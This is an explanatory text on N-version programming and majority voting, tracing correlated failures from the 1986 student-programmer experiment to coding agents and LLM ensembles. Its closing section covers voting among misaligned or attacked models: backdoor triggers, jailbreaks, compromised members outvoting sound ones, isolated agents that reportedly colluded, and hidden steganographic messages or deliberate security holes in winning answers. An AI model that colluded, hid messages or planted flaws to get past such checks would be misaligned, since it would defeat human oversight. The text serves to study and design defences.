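Knight and Leveson attributed both shared faults to gaps in the student programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and did not think the specification caused them. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

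### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph did not accept the experiment as a test of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics pointed out that a later UCLA study had found few identical faults. Six teams, each using a different language, had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs rather than faults, and that the UCLA group had not reported how often its programs failed together. Different faults can also cause failures on the same input. This had puzzled Knight and Leveson in their own programs until they examined what the faulty parts computed, and *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant,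 Knight and Leveson, 1990) gives the details. Their reply is convincing on this point, since the number of identical faults doesn't determine how often programs fail together.

Another objection was that the students had worked too casually, without a prescribed development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. But the programs were better than those from earlier UCLA experiments. In one of those experiments, by Kelly and Avizienis, the average program failed on 27% of test inputs, although those inputs may have been unusually hard. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

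The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long while the UCLA one was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the teams less freedom to differ. But the programs in their experiment were only a few hundred lines each, and nobody had shown that the result would carry over to large systems.

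Joseph also questioned what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, no wrong answer has a majority, yet Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure of the vote. They replied that a system that returns no answer has failed too. The right definition depends on the system. The A310 had a backup procedure for when its two programs disagreed, so a missing answer did far less harm than a wrong one.

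The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA project at four universities, which produced 20 programs with a method close to the one used at UCLA. The project's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the independence assumption. Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that wrote it.

### What voting gained

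Rejecting independence shows that a vote is worse than the formula predicts, but it may still be much better than a single program. In three of the experiments, Knight and Leveson could compare the average failure rate of one program with that of a vote among three:

| Experiment | Programs | One program | Vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% | 19 times |
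| NASA | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 times |
| Kelly and Avizienis | 18 | 27% | 20% | 1.35 times |

Based on the counts of coincident failures in the 1986 experiment, a majority vote of three programs failed on 37 inputs per million, averaged over all possible groups of three, compared with 702 for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1.1. The vote therefore failed 34 times as often as the formula predicts, but it still achieved 95% of the predicted reduction in failures.

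Votes among more programs would have done even better. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among any 17 of them would have been correct on all one million inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested using more programs, with a calculation that allows for coincident failures.

Whether a 19-fold improvement is enough depends on the target. For critical systems in commercial aircraft, the US aviation authority in practice requires at most one failure in a billion hours. A designer can easily reach that figure on paper by multiplying the failure rates of three decent programs, but cannot confirm it by testing. Supporting it with 95% confidence would require about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software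 Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at this level either.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the 48 agent-written programs that had passed the entrance test. They again used a million random inputs, and counted a program as wrong on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The next table compares the two experiments. Most of its vote figures, and the figure of 18 programs, can be calculated from the published counts.

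| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Mean failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Most programs wrong on one input | 8 (30%) | 18 (38%) |
| Mean failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same under independence | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but less reliable when combined by majority vote. Voting cut the agents' mean failures about threefold, from 387 to 131, which is 66% of the reduction expected if the programs had failed independently. The failure rates are not strictly comparable, because the two teams generated their random inputs differently.

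The agents' vote did worse because 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on all 419 if it contains at least two of these programs, as 31% of the possible groups do. This alone gives an average of 131 failures per million inputs. Programs also averaged about 230 other failures, mostly because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Nearly all of these other failures were unique to one program, and voting removed practically all of them, but it reduced the average number of failures on the 419 shared inputs only from 157 to 131.

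A vote of five programs picked at random would still fail on about 111 inputs. A vote among all 48 programs would have been right every time, because fewer than half of them had the shared fault. If more than half had the fault, each added vote would make the result less reliable.

The fault was an error in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

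Using a different language or a different agent did not prevent the fault. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs were in different languages and both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Only the programs written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures, but nobody could have known that before the test.

Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the errors. Their analysis supports this for some faults, such as a disagreement over how to measure an angle, which changes the result when the angle is very close to a limit. The circle fault is different, because the specification required the programs to check whether the points fit, and they checked something else.

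### Generated code on 224 problems

Both launch interceptor experiments used one specification, and a single geometric fault accounts for most of the result with agents. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira and colleagues, covers a much wider range of tasks. They selected 224 programming-contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for language models, and had twelve models write programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The prompts either gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. Five samples for each combination produced about 200,000 programs.

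As in the earlier experiments, programs first had to pass a few basic tests, and 41% failed. The rest were then run on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

The measure of co-failure compares two programs that each fail at least one test. If they fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, and their failures fall on the tests at random, they share

E = FᵢFⱼ/T

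failures on average. The score Z is the number of failures they actually share minus E, divided by the standard deviation of the random overlap. For example, suppose that two programs each fail two of ten tests. By chance they would share 0.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If they fail the same two tests, Z is (2 − 0.4)/0.53 = 3.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, where zero would mean independence. About 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that difficult inputs make failures more alike, but part of the increase in the average score comes from using more tests. With T tests, the score Z cannot exceed √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21, so the same degree of overlap gives a higher score when there are more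 tests.

The score assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any test, so it also counts differences in difficulty between tests as dependence. This matters little to a designer, because coincident failures make a majority vote less reliable whatever their cause.

Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes among three and five programs. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if the majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. If the programs had failed independently, a five-program vote would have reached about 0.95. Redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting achieved, was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five.

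The starting level of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with another count in the same paper, by which only 68% of the programs that survived the basic tests passed all the others. The comparison between different kinds of ensemble is therefore more informative than the absolute level. For votes among three programs, redundancy effectiveness was:

| What the programs vary in | All the same | At least two different |
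|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and this held for each of the twelve. Different languages helped a little, and different prompts hardly helped. The result also depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

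Even so, no combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. Programs from GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while votes among programs from the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest model on its own before building an ensemble.

They also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to find out why they failed. On some problems, the failures looked diverse but had a common origin. One task asks whether values on a grid are connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. On another problem, 254 programs used a slow method and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

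The study has two main limits. Its contest problems are short and precisely specified, which Nogueira and colleagues regard as the most favourable case for independence, and it left out the largest models of the time. The strongest models in the study had the least similar failures, so its averages may overstate how similarly newer models fail. But the experiment by Ron and colleagues included leading models of early 2026, and many of those models' programs still shared the circle fault.

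### What the authors share, and what a program costs

People and language models that write programs from the same specification share its mistakes and hard cases. The students also had similar training and could consult the same textbooks, which Knight and Leveson allowed because programmers at competing companies would do so too. Their education and careers were otherwise separate. One student had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but even that student's program shared several faults with others.

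Language models can share many more sources of error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists training data, a common ancestor model, training procedures, vendors and tools among the possible ones. Using models from different vendors removes only some of these, because the vendors train on much the same public code. Rule-based analysis tools and mathematical proofs do not depend on training data, so they can catch errors that all the models make, but only the kinds they cover.

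The large difference is in the work needed to produce each program. The students recorded spending about 48 hours on each one: 5 reading the specification, 16 designing and writing, and 27 debugging. At that rate, all 27 programs took nearly 1,300 hours. Ron and colleagues obtained 48 usable programs from 69 agent runs, or about 1.4 runs per program. Of the 21 rejected runs, 12 produced no program, five produced one that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues don't give a price per program, but the main expenses now are writing the specification, building a reliable set of tests and running several programs on every input.

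Cheap programs can also help developers find faults before they deploy a vote. The circle fault affects about one random input in 2,400, so a program that has it passes 200 random tests 92% of the time. A developer who ran all 48 programs on 10,000 random inputs would have a 98% chance of seeing an 18 to 30 split at least once. Finding the split requires no reference program, and the developer could use it to identify the condition to check, though it would not prove which side was right.

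## Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A language model that chooses its words partly at random may get a question wrong once and right the next time, whereas a program that fails on an input fails on it every time. Self-consistency uses this variation by sampling several answers from one model and taking a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method as an alternative to *greedy decoding*, the usual approach at the time, which takes the most probable next word at every step and so produces a single chain of reasoning. Self-consistency needed no further training or human labels, and it improved on greedy decoding in every task for all four language models in the study.

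### What more samples can correct

A majority vote over a model's samples corrects random slips, such as an arithmetic error that appears in one chain of reasoning but not in the next. It can't correct an error that the model repeats in most of its samples, because the wrong answer then wins the vote. The gain from adding samples therefore levels off once the vote has removed the random slips, and the remaining failures are on questions where the model consistently makes the same error.

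The gain from voting can be small on medical questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 200 multiple-choice questions on radiology. Voting over 20 samples per question (fewer for two of the models) raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0%. When the models also received passages from a radiology reference site, voting raised it from 80.8% to 81.2%. These questions test knowledge, whereas the 2022 study used multi-step reasoning, where random slips have more chances to occur. The small gain therefore doesn't show that self-consistency has stopped working on long calculations.

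Wind and colleagues also had a radiologist mark the wrong options that could plausibly harm a patient if a doctor acted on them. After voting, the models still chose such an option on 9.1% of questions. In about three quarters of these cases, roughly 19 of 20 samples gave the same answer, so more samples would hardly ever have changed the outcome.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint by Josef Chen of the company KAIKAKU, compares repeated samples from one model with samples from different models. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across separate samples of the best model and 0.42 across different models of similar accuracy. The formula for the effective number of votes therefore gives 1.2 independent votes for nine samples of one model and 2.1 for nine different models.

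### Different models, same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They left out questions that either model of a pair had answered correctly, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their two largest data sets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions:

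| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, measured | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. The chance level assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, so models would agree somewhat more often than chance even if they had learned from entirely different texts.

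This agreement weakens a vote, whatever its cause. Suppose one of three models is right and the other two are wrong. If the wrong answers match, they outvote the right one. If they differ, the vote is a three-way tie, and a random choice is right a third of the time. With four options, the right answer wins on 22% of such questions if the wrong models agree only as often as chance predicts, and on 13% if they agree 60% of the time.

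Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On both leaderboards, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, their statistical model predicts 52% agreement between two models from different companies if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, where the structure of the models is public, having the same base architecture adds about 8 points.

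A different company name is also weak evidence that two models are different. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

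CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a model that barely prefers A to B counts as close to one that barely prefers B to A.

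One less worrying explanation for why more capable models make more similar errors is that the questions they still get wrong are increasingly the misleading ones. Even unrelated models would tend to choose the same wrong option on those. If the official answer is wrong, good models that all give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Similar errors reduce what strong models gain from voting, but these models start out more accurate and don't necessarily fail together more often than weaker ones. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions can't both be wrong on more than 5%, whereas two independent models that are each wrong on 30% would both be wrong on about 9%.

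Similar errors cause a further problem when the voter is a language model. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, without access to the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that marks answers against its own accepts any error it shares with a component. The simple formula for an unreliable voter assumes that the voter fails independently of the components, which isn't true of such a judge.

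### Questions that defeat every model

A vote can't return the right answer if no component gave it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* uses this to set a ceiling on accuracy. If all models are wrong on a share β of questions, no vote among them can be right on more than 1 − β. The same ceiling applies to a *router*, which chooses one model for each question. All 67 models got 5.2% of the mathematics problems wrong, which puts the ceiling at 94.8%, while the best single model was right on 83.6%. In programming, 18 models all failed on five of 63 hard problems.

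The ceiling depends heavily on the form of the question. On each of 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When the same questions were asked without options, all the models failed on the same 10. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models each chose at random among four options, the chance that all of them missed the right one would be about 3 in 10 million. A large pool will therefore almost always contain a right answer to a multiple-choice question, even if every model is guessing.

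In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The 98.4% is therefore no evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't recover them.

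In the same study, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, or 19 more questions, and three other models also beat the vote.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting removed more than a third of the errors made by the average model, which was right on 74.6% of questions. Their conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the strongest models. If the models had been independent and equally accurate, the vote would have been right on about 98% of questions. The redundancy effectiveness is therefore about 0.41, close to the value for generated programs.

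Some of the shared failures had little to do with shared beliefs. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models did not receive, or to a court ruling more recent than their training data. For others, the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models tended to pick a specific option. One question gave the same number in words and in digits, and the two did not match. Supplying the missing document would help with the first kind of question, but a sixteenth model without it would probably fail too.

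Manrique and colleagues also report that the strongest models resemble each other more than models from the same company do. They measure resemblance by how often two models choose the same option, right or wrong. Four models that are each right more than 85% of the time must often agree on the correct answer, so this result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than results from measures that correct for accuracy.

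### How much unanimous agreement proves

Users may take agreement among several models as confirmation. On the Colombian questions, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and wrong on five. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 95% of the time, which is higher than the best model's average accuracy. But the models were unanimous on only about a third of the questions, probably the easier ones. Fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy would practically never have all been wrong on the same question.

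With fewer models, unanimous errors are more common. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models on the radiology questions and counted *synchronized failures*, in which all three chose the same wrong option. Without reference material, these occurred on 5.9% of questions on average. If three models erred independently at 26.5%, the average rate for all 34 models in the study, they would all choose the same wrong option on only about 0.2% of four-option questions.

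| Group | Wrong majority or no majority | Synchronized failures |
|---|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models from different makers | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Three large models from different makers | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of the Qwen model | 20.0% | 7.5% |

The large models came from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, but they had nearly as many synchronized failures as three versions of one model. The two groups differed by one question out of 200, so the test can't show which is safer. It does show that using models from three companies doesn't guarantee different errors. About half of all errors in the group of large models were unanimous, and a system that sends questions to human review only when models disagree would have missed all of them.

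Giving the models retrieved passages made the votes more accurate but did not reduce the synchronized failures. Averaged over the four groups, the error rate fell from 17.0% to 14.5%, while synchronized failures rose from 5.9% to 6.5%, or about one question per group. All three models in a group read the same passages, so a passage that is misleading or leaves out the decisive fact can cause them to fail together, as in the quorums whose reviewers share a data source.

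The voted answers were better than those of the average model in the whole study, but on average slightly less accurate than those of each group's best member. The errors were also concentrated on particular questions. On 15 of the 200, more than half of the 34 models chose an option that could harm a patient. A majority vote among all 34 could not have been right on those 15, so its error rate would have been at least 7.5%.

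### Three models that read chemical hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues ran the best documented test of TMR with language models, in which three models extracted official hazard statements from web pages. Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times. Of the 270 calls in total, three failed because of server errors. The voter counted votes on each hazard statement separately and kept those that at least two models reported. If one model misses one statement and another misses a different one, both statements still get two votes. Merging answers part by part can therefore produce an answer that no component gave, which is an advantage here.

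The vote masked 36 of the 37 errors by single models. The other got through on acetone, where a server error had removed Gemini's answer. This turned the two-out-of-three vote into a series system, in which the two remaining models had to agree on every statement. Qwen left one statement out, so the voted answer lacked it too.

Tunctürk and colleagues also estimated how often the system would fail in use, if 80% of substances had several hazard statements. They varied the failure probability of the voter from 0% to 10%, treating the models' errors as independent:

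| System | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, voter never fails | 3.5% to 6.1% |
| Vote, voter fails 1% of the time | 4.4% to 7.1% |
| Vote, voter fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |
| Vote, voter fails 10% of the time | 13.1% to 15.5% |

Voting protects strongly against the weakest model's errors, but a voter that fails on 5% of inputs removes most of the advantage over Gemini. The estimates show no advantage over GPT-5-mini, even with a perfect voter. Nearly all of the vote's estimated failures come from cases where Gemini and Qwen are both wrong and outvote GPT-5-mini. On substances with several statements, Gemini failed 10% of the time and Qwen 43%, so independent errors would coincide on 4.3% of runs. When such substances make up 80% of the mix, this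 gives the lower limit of 3.5%.

In the actual runs, Gemini and Qwen never failed together, although about three joint failures would be expected if their errors were independent. The sample is too small to show that their errors are complementary. Of the seven substances with several statements, Gemini made errors on only one and Qwen on three. If those substances were random, the probability that the two models had none in common would be 4/7.

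The same problem makes the ranges in the table too narrow. They reflect different prior assumptions about the error rates, and the calculation treats ten runs on one substance as ten separate tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped even more. They chose the nine substances for convenience. The models may also have reproduced the hazard statements from their training data instead of extracting them from the input.

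### Choosing members by their joint errors

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if models fail independently, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. When errors are dependent, choosing less accurate models that fail on different questions may be better.

Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 test questions, and all three are wrong on the same 80. Their majority is wrong on at least those 80. Two other models, D and E, are each wrong on 140 questions. Each pair among A, D and E is wrong together on 20 questions, and no question is missed by all three. A majority of A, D and E is therefore wrong on at most 60 questions, even though D and E are less accurate than B and C. Replacing only C would not have fixed the 80 shared errors, because A and B would still have outvoted the new model.

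A designer can make this choice with a table that records which models failed on which test questions. For small pools, a program can try every group and count how often its majority vote is wrong. For larger pools, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proposes a *greedy* method that starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers add the most information about the right answer to what the group's answers already provide.

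The study tested the method on 8,366 yes-or-no questions made from medical exam questions, with 12 models to choose from. Errors correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. Choosing by accuracy filled most of the group with OpenAI models, while the greedy method, which takes joint errors into account, chose strong models from several companies. With five models, the greedy group had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs. Only the greedy group improved on this, by about half a percentage point.

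Choosing models whose answers differed did not work either. A method that preferred accurate models but penalised similar answers soon added GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 67% of the time, and the method's error rate stopped improving at about 17.3%. Two models can give different answers because one of them is often wrong, and that kind of difference does not help a vote.

Choosing from many possible groups also risks picking one that was merely lucky. A pool of 67 models contains 47,905 groups of three, and some of them will do well on any particular set of 330 questions by chance. The designer therefore needs to check the chosen group on new questions.

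### Rules that use more than the vote count

A well-chosen set of models can still lose its value if the voting rule doesn't account for how their errors are related. Suppose models A and B always give the same answer and are wrong 20% of the time, while C fails independently 10% of the time. A majority vote always follows A and B, so it is wrong 20% of the time. Using the weights that are optimal for independent errors doesn't help, because this counts A and B's shared answer twice, giving it a total weight of 2.77 against 2.20 for C. A rule that treats A and B as one source follows C and is wrong only 10% of the time.

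The general solution is to choose the output based on the whole pattern of answers. Three models that answer yes or no can produce eight patterns. For each pattern, the designer records which answer was right more often in testing, and the voter returns that answer. With enough test data, this rule accounts for unequal accuracy and every form of dependence between the models, including cases where a particular disagreement shows that a usually reliable model is wrong.

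The amount of data needed grows very quickly with the number of models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* tested such a rule on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from a general knowledge test, using 8,000 of them to estimate the patterns. Six well-chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, slightly below the 15% of the best single model. With all 13 models, the error rate rose to 17.1%. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 questions used to estimate them, so the rule often had to rely on patterns that had occurred once or never.

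Without an answer key, a designer can still measure how often two models agree, which can reveal near-duplicates. But agreement rates alone don't distinguish models that are both right from models that make the same error, so the designer needs some questions with known answers before giving a model less weight.

Another possibility is to predict which model will be right on a given question and use only that one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested four such routers on a pool of 15 models. A router that always chose a model that was right would have gained 4.4 percentage points over the best single model. The most successful of the four achieved 9% of that gain, which could easily be due to chance. Another used GPT-5-mini to read each question along with a description of every model's strengths, and it sent every question to the model that was best overall. The wording of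 a question is apparently little help in predicting which model will fail on it.

### When one better model is the better purchase

In a vote of three where ties go to the best model, the other two models can change its answer only by agreeing on a different one. Voting therefore helps exactly when they correct its errors more often than they overrule its right answers. Both cases can be counted on a test set. Suppose the best model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the other two agree on the right answer on 20 of these. On another 45 questions, the best model is right but the other two agree on a wrong answer. The vote is then wrong on 50 − 20 + 45 = 75 questions, so the designer should use the best model alone.

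When models differ in accuracy, their majority vote is often less accurate than the best of them alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* compared the two for all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate on a mix of easier tests and 10 points less accurate on a harder one. Results were better for six models of similar accuracy, where a vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average and was ahead in all 60 random divisions of the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

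Gains of this size are small compared with the differences between models. On the Colombian questions, GLM 4.6 was right 79.0% of the time and the later GLM 5.2 85.6%. One call to GLM 5.2 was more accurate than a vote among all 15 models, including GLM 5.2 itself. Better evidence can raise accuracy even more. When Wind and colleagues gave their models a short explanation written by a clinician, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote these explanations, so this is an upper limit. Passages retrieved by a program raised accuracy only to 76.0%, but that was still a larger gain than the one from repeated sampling.

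Voting is the better choice if several models are about equally good and fail on different questions, or if the designer can't tell which model is best. On the chemical substances with several hazard statements, picking one of the three models at random would give an average failure rate of 17.7%, compared with 1.4% for the vote. A good test removes this advantage by identifying the best model, but only while that model stays the same. Tunctürk and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and Gemini under names that don't specify a fixed version, so the provider could change either model after the test.

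## Voting among components that may be attacked or misaligned

Researchers measured most of these error rates on ordinary questions, not ones designed to defeat a vote. Voting is also a proposed defence against components that fail on purpose, either because an attacker controls them or because they are *misaligned*, meaning that training has given them harmful goals.

The case for voting in this setting is strong because a designer may have good reason to believe that most models in a group are sound, even though nobody can yet certify a particular one. Suppose that five companies each train a model separately, and that each model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If the flaws arise independently, the probability that three or more models are flawed is 0.86%. Otherwise at least three are sound, and the majority is right whenever the sound models are, even if the flawed ones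 lie, coordinate or wait for the most damaging moment. The designer doesn't need to know which models are flawed. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, similarly consider it more realistic to expect that some fraction of separately developed models are safe than to certify any one of them.

The argument requires the flaws to arise independently, however. If all five companies trained on the same poisoned data, the chance of a flawed majority could be 10%, the same as for a single model. A sound majority also protects the system only if the sound models agree on the right answer and a flawed model can do harm only through the vote.

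### Failures that someone aims

A failure probability is an average over some mix of inputs, but an attacker can ignore that mix and look for the inputs on which the majority is most likely to be wrong. A majority of three models may be wrong on only 3 ordinary inputs in a million. But an attacker who finds one input that misleads two of the models can submit it repeatedly, and the majority will be wrong every time, even if that input contributes only one part in a billion to the failure floor.

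Ordinary tests reveal little about such inputs. For example, an attacker might train a model to have a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so a million test questions would almost certainly not include it. The model would pass every test and still fail whenever the attacker used the trigger.

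The combinatorial guarantee still holds when components are attacked or misaligned, because it covers any pattern of errors in which fewer than half of the components are wrong on the input. The designer therefore has to ask how many components a single attacker or training flaw can affect, rather than how often each component fails. To defeat a majority vote with a backdoor, an attacker must plant the same trigger in more than half of the models, which is hard if separate companies trained them on separate data. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be less useful against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them. Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports that attacks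 succeeded 73.8% of the time against one weak judge model and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models.

Compromised components also use up the fault tolerance needed for the sound components' ordinary errors. In the next table, each sound component is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the others, and each compromised one always votes for the wrong answer.

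| Compromised components | Majority of five wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 41.0% |

If two of five components are compromised, the other three must all be right for the majority vote to be correct. The system is therefore wrong almost three times as often as a single sound component. A designer who expects two compromised components needs well over five in total.

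Weighting votes by past accuracy can make a group more vulnerable to a compromised member. In a group of three, a compromised model that answers all the test questions correctly can receive enough weight to outvote the other two, and so decide every vote. Equal weights sacrifice some accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they prevent any one member from outvoting the other two.

### Harm that never reaches the vote

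A vote can prevent harm only if a harmful output needs a majority to take effect. This is the case when the components have no access to the outside world and an ordinary program carries out whatever the majority approves. But many AI agents can send messages, run code and change files by themselves, so one agent could leak a confidential document without the other agents' votes.

For harm of this kind, the components are in series, because one failure is enough. If each of ten systems independently has a 1% chance of causing it, at least one does so with probability

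1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If each of a hundred systems independently has a 1% chance of doing harm, the probability that at least one does so is 63%. Correlated failures make a vote less reliable, but they reduce this risk. If ten such systems always fail together, the risk stays at 1%, and under any other form of dependence it is at most 10%, the sum of their individual risks. Using very different models makes a harmful majority less likely, but it can raise the chance that at least one model does harm alone.

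Most real systems allow both kinds of harm. Suppose a component votes for a harmful action 1% of the time and causes equally serious harm directly with probability b. A single component then does harm with a probability of about 1% + b. For three independent components with a majority vote, the probability is about 0.03% + 3b. Using three components therefore reduces the total risk only if b is below 0.49%. Above that level, it increases the risk, even though the vote works as intended.

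The remedy is to remove the components' direct access, but this can fail. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together.

The winning answer can also contain hidden harm. A voter that groups free-text answers by meaning has to return one component's wording, which may carry a secret message (*steganography*). Similarly, a program that passes all the voter's tests may contain a deliberate security hole. Voting can miss both because it compares only the answers' meaning or tested behaviour.

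### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a form of voting for agents whose tasks have no single right answer. He wanted to build a strong AI system by combining many decisions of a weaker one. If one bad decision spoils the result, a combination of ten decisions is about ten times as likely to fail as a single one. The combined system then serves as the component for the next round, so the failure probability grows with each round. After six rounds, a component that fails once in a million decisions would produce a system that fails 63% of the time. The voting is meant to bring the failure probability back down between rounds, which is called *reliability amplification*.

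In Christiano's model, each agent is a random draw, which is aligned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The procedure for one decision has four steps:

1. Draw three agents.
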